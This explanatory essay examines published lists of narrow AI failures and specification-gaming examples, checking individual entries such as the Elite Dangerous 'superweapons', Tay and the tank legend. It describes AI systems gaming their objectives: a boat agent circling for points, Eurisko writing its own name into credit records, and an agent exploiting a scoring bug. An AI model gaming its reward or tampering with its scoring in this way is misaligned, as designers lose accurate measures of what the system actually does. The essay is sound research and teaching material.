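# Lists of narrow AI failures as evidence for the risk from general AI

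## What the failure lists are and where they came from

A failure list is a collection of mistakes made by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers and enthusiasts compiled at least six of these lists between 2015 and 2019, on a discussion forum, on a wiki, in a spreadsheet and in academic papers. Some compilers mainly wanted to preserve good stories. Others concluded from the stories that future AI systems could fail in ways from which nobody recovers.

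Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) drew that conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* from a timeline of AI failures. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of the Microsoft Corporation, is evidently a joke, and later writers credit the timeline to Yampolskiy alone. One 2016 entry is an AI that was designed to converse with Twitter users and became verbally abusive. This was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who wrote to it. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) note in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* that Tay turned racist within hours of its release.

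Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted from Tay and the other entries that AI failures would become steadily more frequent and more serious as the systems became more capable. They wrote that after general AI arrives, "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns". They considered the failures of present systems comparable to ordinary breaches of computer security, in which someone loses money, privacy or occasionally a life, and everyone else gets another try. They thought a superintelligent system might not allow another try, because a single failure could destroy everybody.

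Yampolskiy thought the past failures of narrow systems could tell us a great deal about general AI. A reader could just as easily suppose that the failure of the chatbot Tay shows something only about Tay. People have tried to connect narrow failures to general AI in several ways, all of which rely on a few terms that the lists' compilers did not always use consistently.

### Narrow AI, general AI and catastrophe

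Yampolskiy and Spellchecker distinguish narrow AI from general AI by what it takes to move a system to a new job. A narrow system handles one task or domain and needs substantial redesign before it can handle another. Their examples are Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which cannot sort mail, and Watson, IBM's quiz-show champion, which cannot drive a car. A general AI could work across domains without such redesign, just as an average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter, perhaps after some teaching.

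Superintelligence is a step beyond general AI, an AI that far exceeds people. Scott and Yampolskiy describe it as many times more intelligent than the smartest human, if only because it thinks many times faster. They also hold that general AI will inevitably lead to superintelligence, and they think this is less contentious than any estimate of when general AI will arrive. It is still a prediction and not part of either definition. The two terms are easy to confuse. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker go from AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for general AI) to the failure of a superintelligent system and back to AGI within a few sentences.

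A catastrophic failure is one whose harm is society-wide or irreversible, up to human extinction. Some authors use a narrower definition. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, count only human extinction or the end of civilisation, and leave out mass unemployment and accidents with self-driving cars.

Neither definition requires the failing system to be general. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several routes to catastrophe through narrow AI, such as a computer virus with enough AI to adapt itself to many kinds of hardware, including the systems that control nuclear weapons. They also adopt Yampolskiy's forecast that failures will become more likely and more serious over time. They expect the peak to come between the first self-improving AI and the moment when some AI, or group of AIs, gains global power.

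### Rewards, fitness, errors and failures

Many of the systems on the lists learned their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that turns what the system does into a number.

*Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, describes a well-known case in which Randløv and Alstrøm were training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a particular place. To speed up the learning, they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, but they set no penalty for riding away. The program learned to ride in tiny circles near the start, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that went towards the goal and received no penalty for the part that went back.

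An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, copies them with small random changes, and selects which copies go on to the next round. In most engineering work, the algorithm selects with a fitness function, a score meant to measure what the researcher wants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot that has to learn a stable gait. The researcher scores each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, and the algorithm copies the ones that got farthest. Other experiments use no score and let digital organisms compete for resources such as processor time.

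Scott and Yampolskiy also borrow a distinction from software safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A failure is an event in which a system does not perform its expected function over a specified time and under specified conditions. An error is a state that may lead to a failure. In the bicycle experiment, the error was the penalty missing from the reward function since the designers wrote it, and the failure was the circling.

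### The lists in order of date

Yampolskiy compiled failures as a basis for forecasts, several others compiled them to teach and persuade, and the founder of the AI Incident Database wanted a record that engineers could search.

AAAI, the field's main American society, held a symposium on AI failures at Stanford in March 2006, well before any of these lists appeared. In the abstract, AAAI's *What Went Wrong and Why*, the organisers compared bugs to the failed culture that led Fleming to penicillin, and complained that academic writing rarely mentions them. The symposium led to a special issue of the society's magazine, AI Magazine's *Vol. 29 No. 2* (2008). One of its articles is by Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko, built to make discoveries, was later included in both the LessWrong thread and Yampolskiy's timeline because it had cheated.

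A second workshop followed in Chicago in July 2008. Its chairs hoped to go beyond anecdotes and learn whether a "hidden structure" lay behind researchers' tendency to make mistakes, one that could guide later research (Thompson 2008, *CFP*). The one-day programme had invited talks and four papers. The lessons were for people building the next system, and the call for papers did not mention general AI.

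The LessWrong thread dates from 2015. The poster offered a few past examples to get readers thinking about how AIs could misbehave. The opening post now has six, one of which must have been added later because it concerns a 2016 video game bug. Readers contributed others, including a school timetabling program whose user had forgotten to enter the distances for a cafeteria. The program treated the missing distances as zero and sent every student who had to change buildings through the cafeteria, which reduced their calculated travel distance to zero. Other contributions didn't involve computers, such as the popular but poorly documented story that people in British India bred cobras to collect a bounty on them.

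Yampolskiy's timeline came out in October 2016 with sixteen entries from 1959 to 2016. Its stated aim was to analyse reported failures and extrapolate from them to future AIs. The discussion around the timeline drew partly on the LessWrong thread, but one story changed slightly. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that the bicycle circled the target, whereas in the thread it circled near the start.

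Several lists appeared in quick succession in 2018. In February, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, published *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018), a short wiki page that it labelled highly incomplete. The page included unexpected solutions whether they came from a badly specified goal or simply from a very successful search.

In March Lehman and colleagues published 27 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, drawn from the work of more than 50 researchers. They had asked for submissions on the field's mailing lists and chosen from over 90. When an experiment goes wrong in an amusing way, the researchers fix the bug, rerun the experiment and tell the story at conferences, and in time people garble or forget it. To preserve these stories, the paper gives first-hand accounts that the contributors had checked. Lehman and colleagues also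 wanted to show biologists how lifelike digital evolution can be. The LessWrong poster instead read the collection with AI risk in mind, and pointed out in a follow-up post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, that current agents already did these things, so believing in them didn't require a theory about a future superintelligence.

In April, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged the scattered collections into one spreadsheet. She included only cases of specification gaming, in which a system literally satisfies the stated objective but does not do what the designer intended. The list began with 30 examples, and readers added 20 more through a public form. She estimated that the work took her about ten hours. Krakovna meant the list as a resource for AI safety research and discussion, and she found that the examples were more persuasive together. People who hear of one case tend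 to reply that the designer could have closed that loophole, but they are less likely to say so after seeing fifty.

The journal version of the timeline, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), followed in November. Its stated purpose was to explain how intelligent systems can fail and how AI safety differs from cybersecurity. According to Scott and Yampolskiy, the list had by then grown to several dozen failures. Yampolskiy called it a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. That is hard to reconcile with the thread he had cited two years before, or with Krakovna's public spreadsheet from that spring, unless a data set must meet a stricter standard than a list.

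In July 2019, Peter Scott and Yampolskiy classified AI failures by type instead of listing them by date. Their paper covers more than fifty reported cases, nearly all from 2016 to 2019, and some hypothetical ones, mostly from films. They wanted a classification that would make it easier to choose a response when a system fails, and that developers could use to assess risks beforehand.

By this time several people were keeping lists in Google Docs and on GitHub, among them Catherine Olsson, who worked in technology, and Patrick Hall, who worked in the legal field. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, praised these efforts but thought they were of little use to developers, who had to search through links for cases relevant to their product. He also thought each list reflected one compiler's view of what mattered. In November 2020 he opened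 the AI Incident Database as an alternative, modelled on the accident records of commercial aviation. It started with more than 1,000 reports, though many reports covered the same events, and he thanked Yampolskiy and Olsson, among others, for sending in cases. The database held 92 separate incidents when *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) appeared, and 874 on 13 January 2025, when researchers downloaded all of it for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025).

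McGregor wrote for product managers drawing up requirements, risk officers, engineers, and researchers who want to cite a case. This affects how he treats an incident that Scott and Yampolskiy also list, in which a facial recognition system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after a camera picked up her photograph on the side of a bus. Scott and Yampolskiy classify it as a negligent failure that someone could have foreseen but that would have been very difficult to prevent. McGregor lists it as incident 36 and imagines an engineer building a self-driving car who finds it in a search and adds pictures of people to the safety tests.

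## What the timelines counted as an AI failure

The 2016 timeline by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker has sixteen entries, each one line long with a footnote or reference for its source. Ten date from 2015 or 2016, which matters for the argument that AI failures are increasing. The table shortens the entries and gives the type of source for each.

| Year | What went wrong, according to the timeline | Kind of source |
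|---|---|---|
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver failed to solve real-world problems | Wikipedia |
| 1982 | Software built to make discoveries discovered how to cheat | Journalism |
| 1983 | An early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack | Wikipedia |
| 2010 | Complex AI trading software caused a trillion-dollar flash crash | Journalism, on another subject |
| 2011 | An assistant told "call me an ambulance" began to call the user Ambulance | Journalism |
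| 2013 | Object-recognition networks saw phantom objects in noise images | Research paper |
| 2015 | An email reply generator wrote inappropriate responses | Company blog |
| 2015 | A robot for grabbing car parts grabbed and killed a man | Journalism |
| 2015 | Image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas | Journalism |
| 2015 | An adult-content filter let inappropriate content through | Journalism |
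| 2016 | Software for predicting reoffending acted racist | Journalism |
| 2016 | Game characters designed unauthorised superweapons | Journalism |
| 2016 | A patrol robot collided with a child | Journalism |
| 2016 | A Go program of world-champion level lost a game | Journalism |
| 2016 | A self-driving car had a deadly accident | Journalism |
| 2016 | A Twitter chatbot became verbally abusive | Journalism |

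### The rules for admission

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that the media reported many AI failures, but that most of these turned out on closer examination to have other causes. They therefore counted only failures of "intended intelligence", meaning mistakes produced by the intelligence a system was designed to exhibit. They listed only the first occurrence of each failure, because the same problems recurred in later years. They also excluded failures caused intentionally, such as by hacking.

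Under the intended-intelligence rule, autocorrect fails as an AI when it replaces the right word with a wrong one, because choosing the word is the part of its job that was supposed to need intelligence. If it crashes the phone, that is only a software fault. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker made the same distinction for deadly accidents. They wrote that software and industrial robots had caused such accidents since the early days of both, but that the accidents did not follow from whatever intelligence the systems had.

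Just below the list, they withdrew much of this. They noted that spam filters block important emails and satellite navigation gives wrong directions, so they found it harder to think of AIs that don't fail than of AIs that do. Under what they called the most extreme interpretation, any program with an "if statement" is a form of narrow AI, and all its bugs are AI failures. Nearly every program has an if statement, which makes it do one thing or another depending on a condition. They did not say how close their own list came to this interpretation.

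The journal version that Yampolskiy published in 2018 used a wider definition that counts any performance below an acceptable level as a failure. Under this definition, the cause of the poor performance no longer matters, and it is unclear who decides what is acceptable. The 2018 list also includes the DAO, an investment fund run by code on the Ethereum blockchain, which lost about $50 million in 2016. The timeline was supposed to leave out hacks, but most of the headlines that the AI Incident Database has collected about the DAO call the loss a hack or an exploit.

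In 2020 Yampolskiy republished the list in Mind Matters, with twenty entries, as *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*. This time he named some of the other causes that disqualify a story, "such as bugs in code or mistakes in design". Ruling out design mistakes excludes too much. Earlier in the same article he gives poorly designed reward functions as a standard source of AI failure, and one of the four entries he added is an AI agent that exploited a badly chosen reward. Ruling out bugs would also exclude at least one entry that he kept, the superweapons.

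### The superweapons in Elite Dangerous

Elite Dangerous is an online space game by the British company Frontier. In May 2016 an update made its computer-controlled pilots, or non-player characters (NPCs), better at fighting and let players modify their own weapons. Players then began losing ships within seconds to enemies with guns that should not have existed. PC Gamer reported in *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* that the AI was building entirely new weapons. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that game NPCs had "designed unauthorized superweapons", and cited a Kotaku UK article whose web address includes the words "skynet is here".

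The *NPC AI update* from Frontier, the game's developer, attributed the weapons to a networking issue that had merged the statistics of different guns, producing, for example, a rail gun with the firing rate of a pulse laser. The company also joked that it did not think the AI had become sentient.

Mark Allen, the programmer who found the bug, explained it in a forum post that players copied into the thread *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016). The game describes each weapon with 40 to 50 values, such as range and rate of fire, and each weapon has a pointer to where those values are stored in memory. Allen had rewritten the pointers so that they could also point to the values of a modified weapon. In an online game, the players' machines run the NPCs, and control of an NPC sometimes passes from one machine to another. A particular sequence of events during that handover, together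 with some speed optimisations and Allen's misunderstanding of a networking function, left a weapon's pointer directed at a different weapon's values. The game's checks didn't catch the mistake because those values were valid for some weapon.

In his main example, an NPC had a railgun whose pointer led to the data for a slugshot, a kind of shotgun. The game used the slugshot's values to calculate ammunition, power and heat, and ordered twelve shots. Another part of the program still recorded the weapon as a railgun, so it fired twelve railgun shots. Players' own weapons never had this bug, because a player's ship never changes machines.

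So the NPCs did not design the guns. The bug was in memory handling and networking, and it would have given the same guns to an NPC that only flew in a straight line. Players had copied Allen's post by 1 June 2016, two days before the date of the Kotaku article and about four months before the timeline came out. The 2020 reprint still included the entry.

### The Volkswagen robot

In June 2015 a robot killed a 22-year-old contractor at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, near Kassel in Germany. He was installing the machine with a colleague, according to Kokalitcheva's *Worker killed by robot at VW plant* (2015), when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. A Volkswagen spokesman said that initial conclusions pointed to human error and that the robot normally handled car parts within a confined area, according to the Associated Press report in Manufacturing AUTOMATION, *Robot kills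 man at German Volkswagen plant* (2015). Controls, Drives & Automation's *Robot kills worker at VW plant* (2015) added that the man had reportedly been standing inside the safety cage, and that the robot was not one of the newer lightweight models built to work beside people.

The robot arm repeated programmed movements, so the death wasn't an AI failure, whether a person or a faulty part set the arm moving. Volkswagen had an interest in blaming human error, and Automobilwoche, a German trade paper, reported that the official investigation was still open. The AI Incident Database lists the death as incident 24, but the annotator's note on it reads "no AI linked to the robot".

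The 2015 entry, "a robot for grabbing auto parts grabbed and killed a man", breaks two of the timeline's rules. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker exclude industrial-robot accidents a few lines above the list, and their footnote to that sentence leads to the Wikipedia article on Kenji Urada, a Japanese factory worker whom a robot killed in 1981. The 2015 death was therefore also not the first of its kind, as the timeline required. The entry may have been included because its wording makes the accident look like a recognition error, as if the robot had mistaken the man for a car part.

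### The Soviet false alarm

On 26 September 1983 an alarm in a bunker near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge, judged the alarm to be false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that it came at a tense time, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner. The usual explanation is that the satellite system registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as a launch.

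Whether this was an AI failure depends on whether detecting a missile launch takes intelligence. The system had to distinguish patterns of light, and a designer today might well use machine learning for that. In 1983 nobody would have called it AI, and the published accounts are mostly about Petrov. Chatham House, the London policy institute, uses the incident as a case study in how people make nuclear decisions under uncertainty.

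The first-occurrence rule causes more trouble. In October 1960, the American early-warning system at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack when its radar detected the rising moon. If the 1983 alarm was an AI failure, so was the 1960 alarm, and the 1983 alarm was not the first of its kind.

This is nonetheless the most important entry on the list for anyone interested in catastrophe, since it is the only one of the sixteen with a short and plausible path to a society-wide disaster. The danger came from an ordinary detection system connected to a nuclear command, not from a general AI, and a person positioned between the two prevented the disaster.

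### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, briefly erasing about a trillion dollars of market value, and then mostly recovered. The timeline lists "complex AI stock trading software" as the cause.

According to the findings that the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that September, a large investor used a very simple automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms began buying the contracts and trading them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market.

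That program was simple, used no machine learning, and did exactly what its rule required. The failure lay with the people who chose a rule without a price limit, and with a market in which many automated traders reacted to one another. One could call the whole market a kind of machine, but nobody intended to build it or to make it intelligent.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with helping to cause the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to mislead other traders about supply. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, a month after the timeline appeared. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. If his orders contributed a lot, the crash had an intentional cause, and the timeline's rules exclude it for that reason too.

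### The lost game of Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In their introduction, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker include "Go playing deep neural network beats world champion" among ten developments meant to show how fast AI is progressing. A few pages later, they count the game that AlphaGo lost as one of the sixteen failures.

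They could defend listing AlphaGo's loss with their own generalisation that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". AlphaGo was designed to win at Go, and on 13 March 2016 it lost a game. This was certainly a failure of intended intelligence, since the program misjudged the position after an unexpected move by Lee. But earlier Go programs had lost games for decades, so the 2016 loss can only be a first occurrence if losing at championship level is a separate kind of failure. It is also hard to see how AlphaGo fell below an acceptable level, as the 2018 wording requires, when it won the match.

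The first-occurrence rule works only if someone has decided which failures are of the same kind, and neither paper did so. The 2016 list treats the gorilla labels, the reoffending software and the abusive chatbot as three different failures, although all three entries are about racism or abuse. The 2020 reprint adds a beauty-contest AI that rated dark-skinned contestants lower. Depending on how broadly a compiler defined each kind of failure, the list could have merged some of these entries or included dozens more. Similarly, the 2018 self-driving car crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a new entry only if killing a pedestrian is a different failure from killing the driver.

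### Tay and the noise images

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is one of two entries that fit poorly with the rule against intentional causes. Tay became abusive partly because some Twitter users set out to make it abusive, and in its apology Microsoft described a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. Deliberately feeding a system bad input until it misbehaves is close to hacking. It is reasonable to reply that Tay should have coped with hostile users, since a public chatbot is certain to meet them, but the same argument applies equally to most computer security failures, which the timeline excludes.

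For the phantom objects of 2013, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who searched for tiny changes to a picture that would make a network misclassify it and found them easy to produce. The network's mistake was real, and it came from the intelligence that the designers had intended. But the picture that caused it was an attack, even if the attackers were scientists who published their method. The timeline's description is also slightly off, because the pictures in that paper were ordinary photographs with small alterations, not images of noise.

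### The tank story

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker divided AI failures into mistakes during learning and mistakes during performance. Their main example of a learning mistake is a computer vision system that was supposed to classify pictures of tanks but learned to distinguish the backgrounds instead. The example is not on the timeline. They called it frequently cited and took it from a 2008 book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

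In Yudkowsky's version, the US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The researchers trained it on half of their 200 photographs, and it classified the other half correctly. The Pentagon then tried it on its own photographs and found it no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky wrote in August 2008 that he had come across several versions of the story but had never found an original source.

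In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on statistics and AI, collected versions of the story about a neural network trained to recognize tanks and concluded that the event probably never happened. The versions contradict one another on almost every detail. They disagree about whether the tanks were in sunshine or under cloud, and in some the network was sorting American tanks from Russian ones. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said the network had picked up a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Another author blamed the angle of the shadows, because the photographer had taken the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch. Depending on the version, the story takes place in the early days of neural networks, in the 1980s, or during the Gulf War.

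The oldest written version that Branwen found is from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year in nearly the same words, but left out "legend". Jeff Kaufman, who looked into the story separately in *Detecting Tanks*, found it suspicious that even the earliest sources are hedged and that nobody who had worked on such a project ever came forward to clarify what happened.

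There was a real project behind the tank story. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. Branwen found no trace of a failure in the 1964 paper or in Kanal's recollections. Branwen also doubted that the system could have learned to recognise the weather, because its processing removed the photographs' overall brightness.

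Branwen thinks the story of the failed tank detector probably began with an objection from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, later recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. At the end he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Because the results were classified, nobody outside the project could check whether he was right, and over the years people began to describe the failure he suggested as something that had happened.

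Writers can also mistake a well-documented experiment for an accidental failure. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice the flaw. Branwen quotes a 2017 article that describes the classifier as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident.

Branwen accepts that networks pick up irrelevant features of their training data, but thinks the legend exaggerates the problem. Branwen advises people to use real examples and to worry more about systems that optimise the wrong objective. The AI Incident Database still lists the tanks as incident 29, with Branwen's refutation attached as *Report 422*.

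### Where the entries came from

Twelve of the sixteen entries rely on journalism, two on Wikipedia, one on a company blog and one on a research paper. In their acknowledgements, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thank Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples. The list therefore largely reflects which AI stories the press covered and which ones those contacts sent in.

The note for the flash crash links to a Gawker article about a program that judges use to predict future crimes, not the trading software. This is probably a copying mistake, since the entry on reoffending software has the same link. The paper's introduction does cite Wikipedia's article on the crash.

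Press sources led to worse errors where the compilers repeated a headline. The robot and the superweapons both fail the intended-intelligence rule, based on facts that reporters or the developers had made public within days. The compilers could have checked both in a few minutes, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had warned that most media examples turn out to have other causes when examined closely.

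### Which entries survive

Nine of the sixteen pass all three rules fairly easily. They are the General Problem Solver, the cheating discovery program (Eurisko), the assistant and the ambulance, the email replies, the gorilla labels, the adult-content filter, the reoffending software, the patrol robot and the self-driving car. Some of these still need a slightly generous reading. The General Problem Solver was a research program whose methods turned out not to extend to real problems, so its failure was not a single event. The car was a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver.

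Whether four of the entries qualify depends on how one reads the rules. The Soviet alarm qualifies if detecting a launch takes intelligence and the alarm of 1960 does not rule it out. The lost Go game qualifies if losing one game in five is a failure. Tay and the phantom objects qualify if deliberate provocation does not count as an intentional cause.

The Volkswagen robot, the flash crash and the superweapons fail the intended-intelligence rule. All three would pass under the "if statement" reading, since a program controlled each of them. So would everything on Wikipedia's list of software bugs, to which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker refer the reader at that point, and the rule would then exclude almost nothing.

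## Lists of systems that gamed their objectives

Victoria Krakovna's spreadsheet has a stricter entry rule than Yampolskiy's timelines. It covers only specification gaming, so an entry needs a stated objective, an intention that differs from it, and a system whose behaviour exposed the difference. Readers can usually check all three because the person who set the objective often reported what happened.

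*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes between the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, the design specification, which is the proxy the designer writes into the system, and the revealed specification, which is what the system does. In its example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might write a formula that rewards the robot for keeping away from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. That formula has no term for a broken mug, so the robot could score well and still deliver a broken mug.

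### The boat race

In 2016 OpenAI was training reinforcement learning agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

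The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing after being knocked over. It drove in a large circle, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. Yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally. Anyone who saw only the benchmark scores would have thought that OpenAI had a superhuman racing agent.

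Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that helps an agent learn a distant goal. This is slightly off, because the points were the game's own score and nobody at OpenAI had added them. The mathematics of shaping still explains the circling. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is then

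F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the algorithm shrinks later rewards. If γ is 1, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, since every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ is below 1, the extra rewards over an endless run add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Either way, driving in circles earns nothing. In CoastRunners every lap of the lagoon earned three targets' worth of points. The simulated bicycle on the LessWrong thread circled for the same reason.

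### The creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. A small neural network controlled the forces at each creature's joints and evolved along with its body. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement. His fitness function was each creature's average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds.

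Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and then fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. Falling is an easy way to gain speed because a tall body starts with a lot of potential energy. The middle of a rigid ten-metre pole that topples about its foot, for example, moves five metres horizontally, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before he began measuring its movement.

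Peter Krčah had less success when he later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were towers that stood still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower could not raise. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air as it turned over.

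### Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic

Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. His previous program, AM, had fixed heuristics. It rediscovered a good deal of elementary number theory, but then its share of useful concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat concluded that the heuristics had to change along with the subject, so he let Eurisko create and modify its own.

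Eurisko stored every concept, including every heuristic, as a set of labelled slots. The Worth slot held a number up to 1,000. When Eurisko designed fleets for a war game, the Worth of energy guns started at 500 and dropped to 100 after ordinary armour stopped them in simulated battles. The My Creator slot held the name of the person or heuristic that had produced the concept.

During one run Lenat noticed that the Worth of a new heuristic kept rising, which suggested a valuable find, but the heuristic did nothing useful. It searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its own name in their My Creator slots. Johnson gives no formula for Worth, but the trick could only have worked if Eurisko raised a heuristic's Worth when concepts listed under its name did well, even if the heuristic had not led to those concepts as Lenat wanted.

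The boat and the falling creatures earned high scores in ways their designers had not intended, but they did not alter the scoring. Eurisko's heuristic altered the records from which the program calculated the score. It could do this because Lenat had deliberately let the program modify so much of itself. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that he even stored the main control loop as a set of concepts so that the program could rewrite it, although every such attempt produced bugs.

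None of these systems understood what its designer wanted. In the first comment under Krakovna's blog post, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, a reader objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest the system knows the user's intent and decides to violate it. This is a fair complaint about the words, but the definition doesn't require such knowledge. It depends only on whether the result matches what the designer had in mind.

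### How the two lists came together

Lehman and colleagues made everyone behind a selected story a co-author, which gave contributors a reason to come forward and made them answerable for the details. The tank story would have been hard to include, because nobody could have been listed as its co-author.

Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four groups. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. In the second, evolution exploited a bug in the software or hardware, such as one in Sims's simulator that threw a creature into the air when it knocked two of its own corners together. The other two groups, which don't involve gaming, cover solutions that were better than the researcher had thought possible and solutions that resembled those of living things. Lehman and colleagues think that badly chosen fitness functions are probably the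 most common source of surprise in their field. They may well be right, but they describe their selection as "greatest hits," so it cannot show how common each source is.

Krakovna mostly merged and checked examples. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, her April 2018 post, she limited the list to behaviours that are clearly hacks and not merely poor solutions. She also rejected submissions that were only surprising. The list had about 50 entries by the time LessWrong readers voted on the best posts of 2018 (the results came out in January 2020) and about 60 by April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of the spreadsheet, has 62. Its newest source is a 2021 paper in which a simulated animal rewarded for forward speed spun until the numbers in the simulator overflowed. Fourteen of the 62 entries come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues.

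Each row cites and links to the original source, usually a research paper or the researcher's own post. A few sources are weaker, such as a tweet about a Roomba that learned to drive backwards because it had no bump sensors at the rear. Krakovna's sources are still much better than those of the 2016 timeline, which relied mainly on the press.

Her screening let through a few entries that don't fit. One is the Elite Dangerous superweapons, although the entry itself quotes the explanation that a networking issue caused them. No system was optimising anything, so there was no objective to game. Another is Eurisko's fleet, which won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981. The entry describes "stationary and defenseless ships", but according to Johnson most of the 96 ships were slow because they carried so much armour. Lenat wanted to win under the published rules and did, so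 this could be called gaming only from the organisers' point of view. They disliked the result and changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982.

Krakovna and colleagues place gaming at one end of a range of unexpected solutions. At the other end they place AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which astonished Go experts and helped win the game. They know of no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. A researcher who only wants to test a learning algorithm may even welcome a loophole, because finding it shows that the algorithm is good at getting reward.

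### Badly designed rewards and reward tampering

In her review of the list for the LessWrong vote, Krakovna divided the entries by where the mistake lay. If the designer chose the wrong reward, as in the boat race, the agent is gaming the design. If the designer chose a reasonable reward but the computer calculated it incorrectly, she called it reward tampering. Her example was an agent that learned to play Qbert, an arcade game in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. Points were a sensible reward, but the agent discovered a bug that kept the game from moving on to the second round. The platforms began to blink, and the game mistakenly gave the agent close to a million points.

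She added that nobody yet had a real example of an agent gaining control of the channel through which it receives its reward. She thought this was probably because agents could do too few things then. She saw exploiting a bug that awards points as different in kind from being able to set the points.

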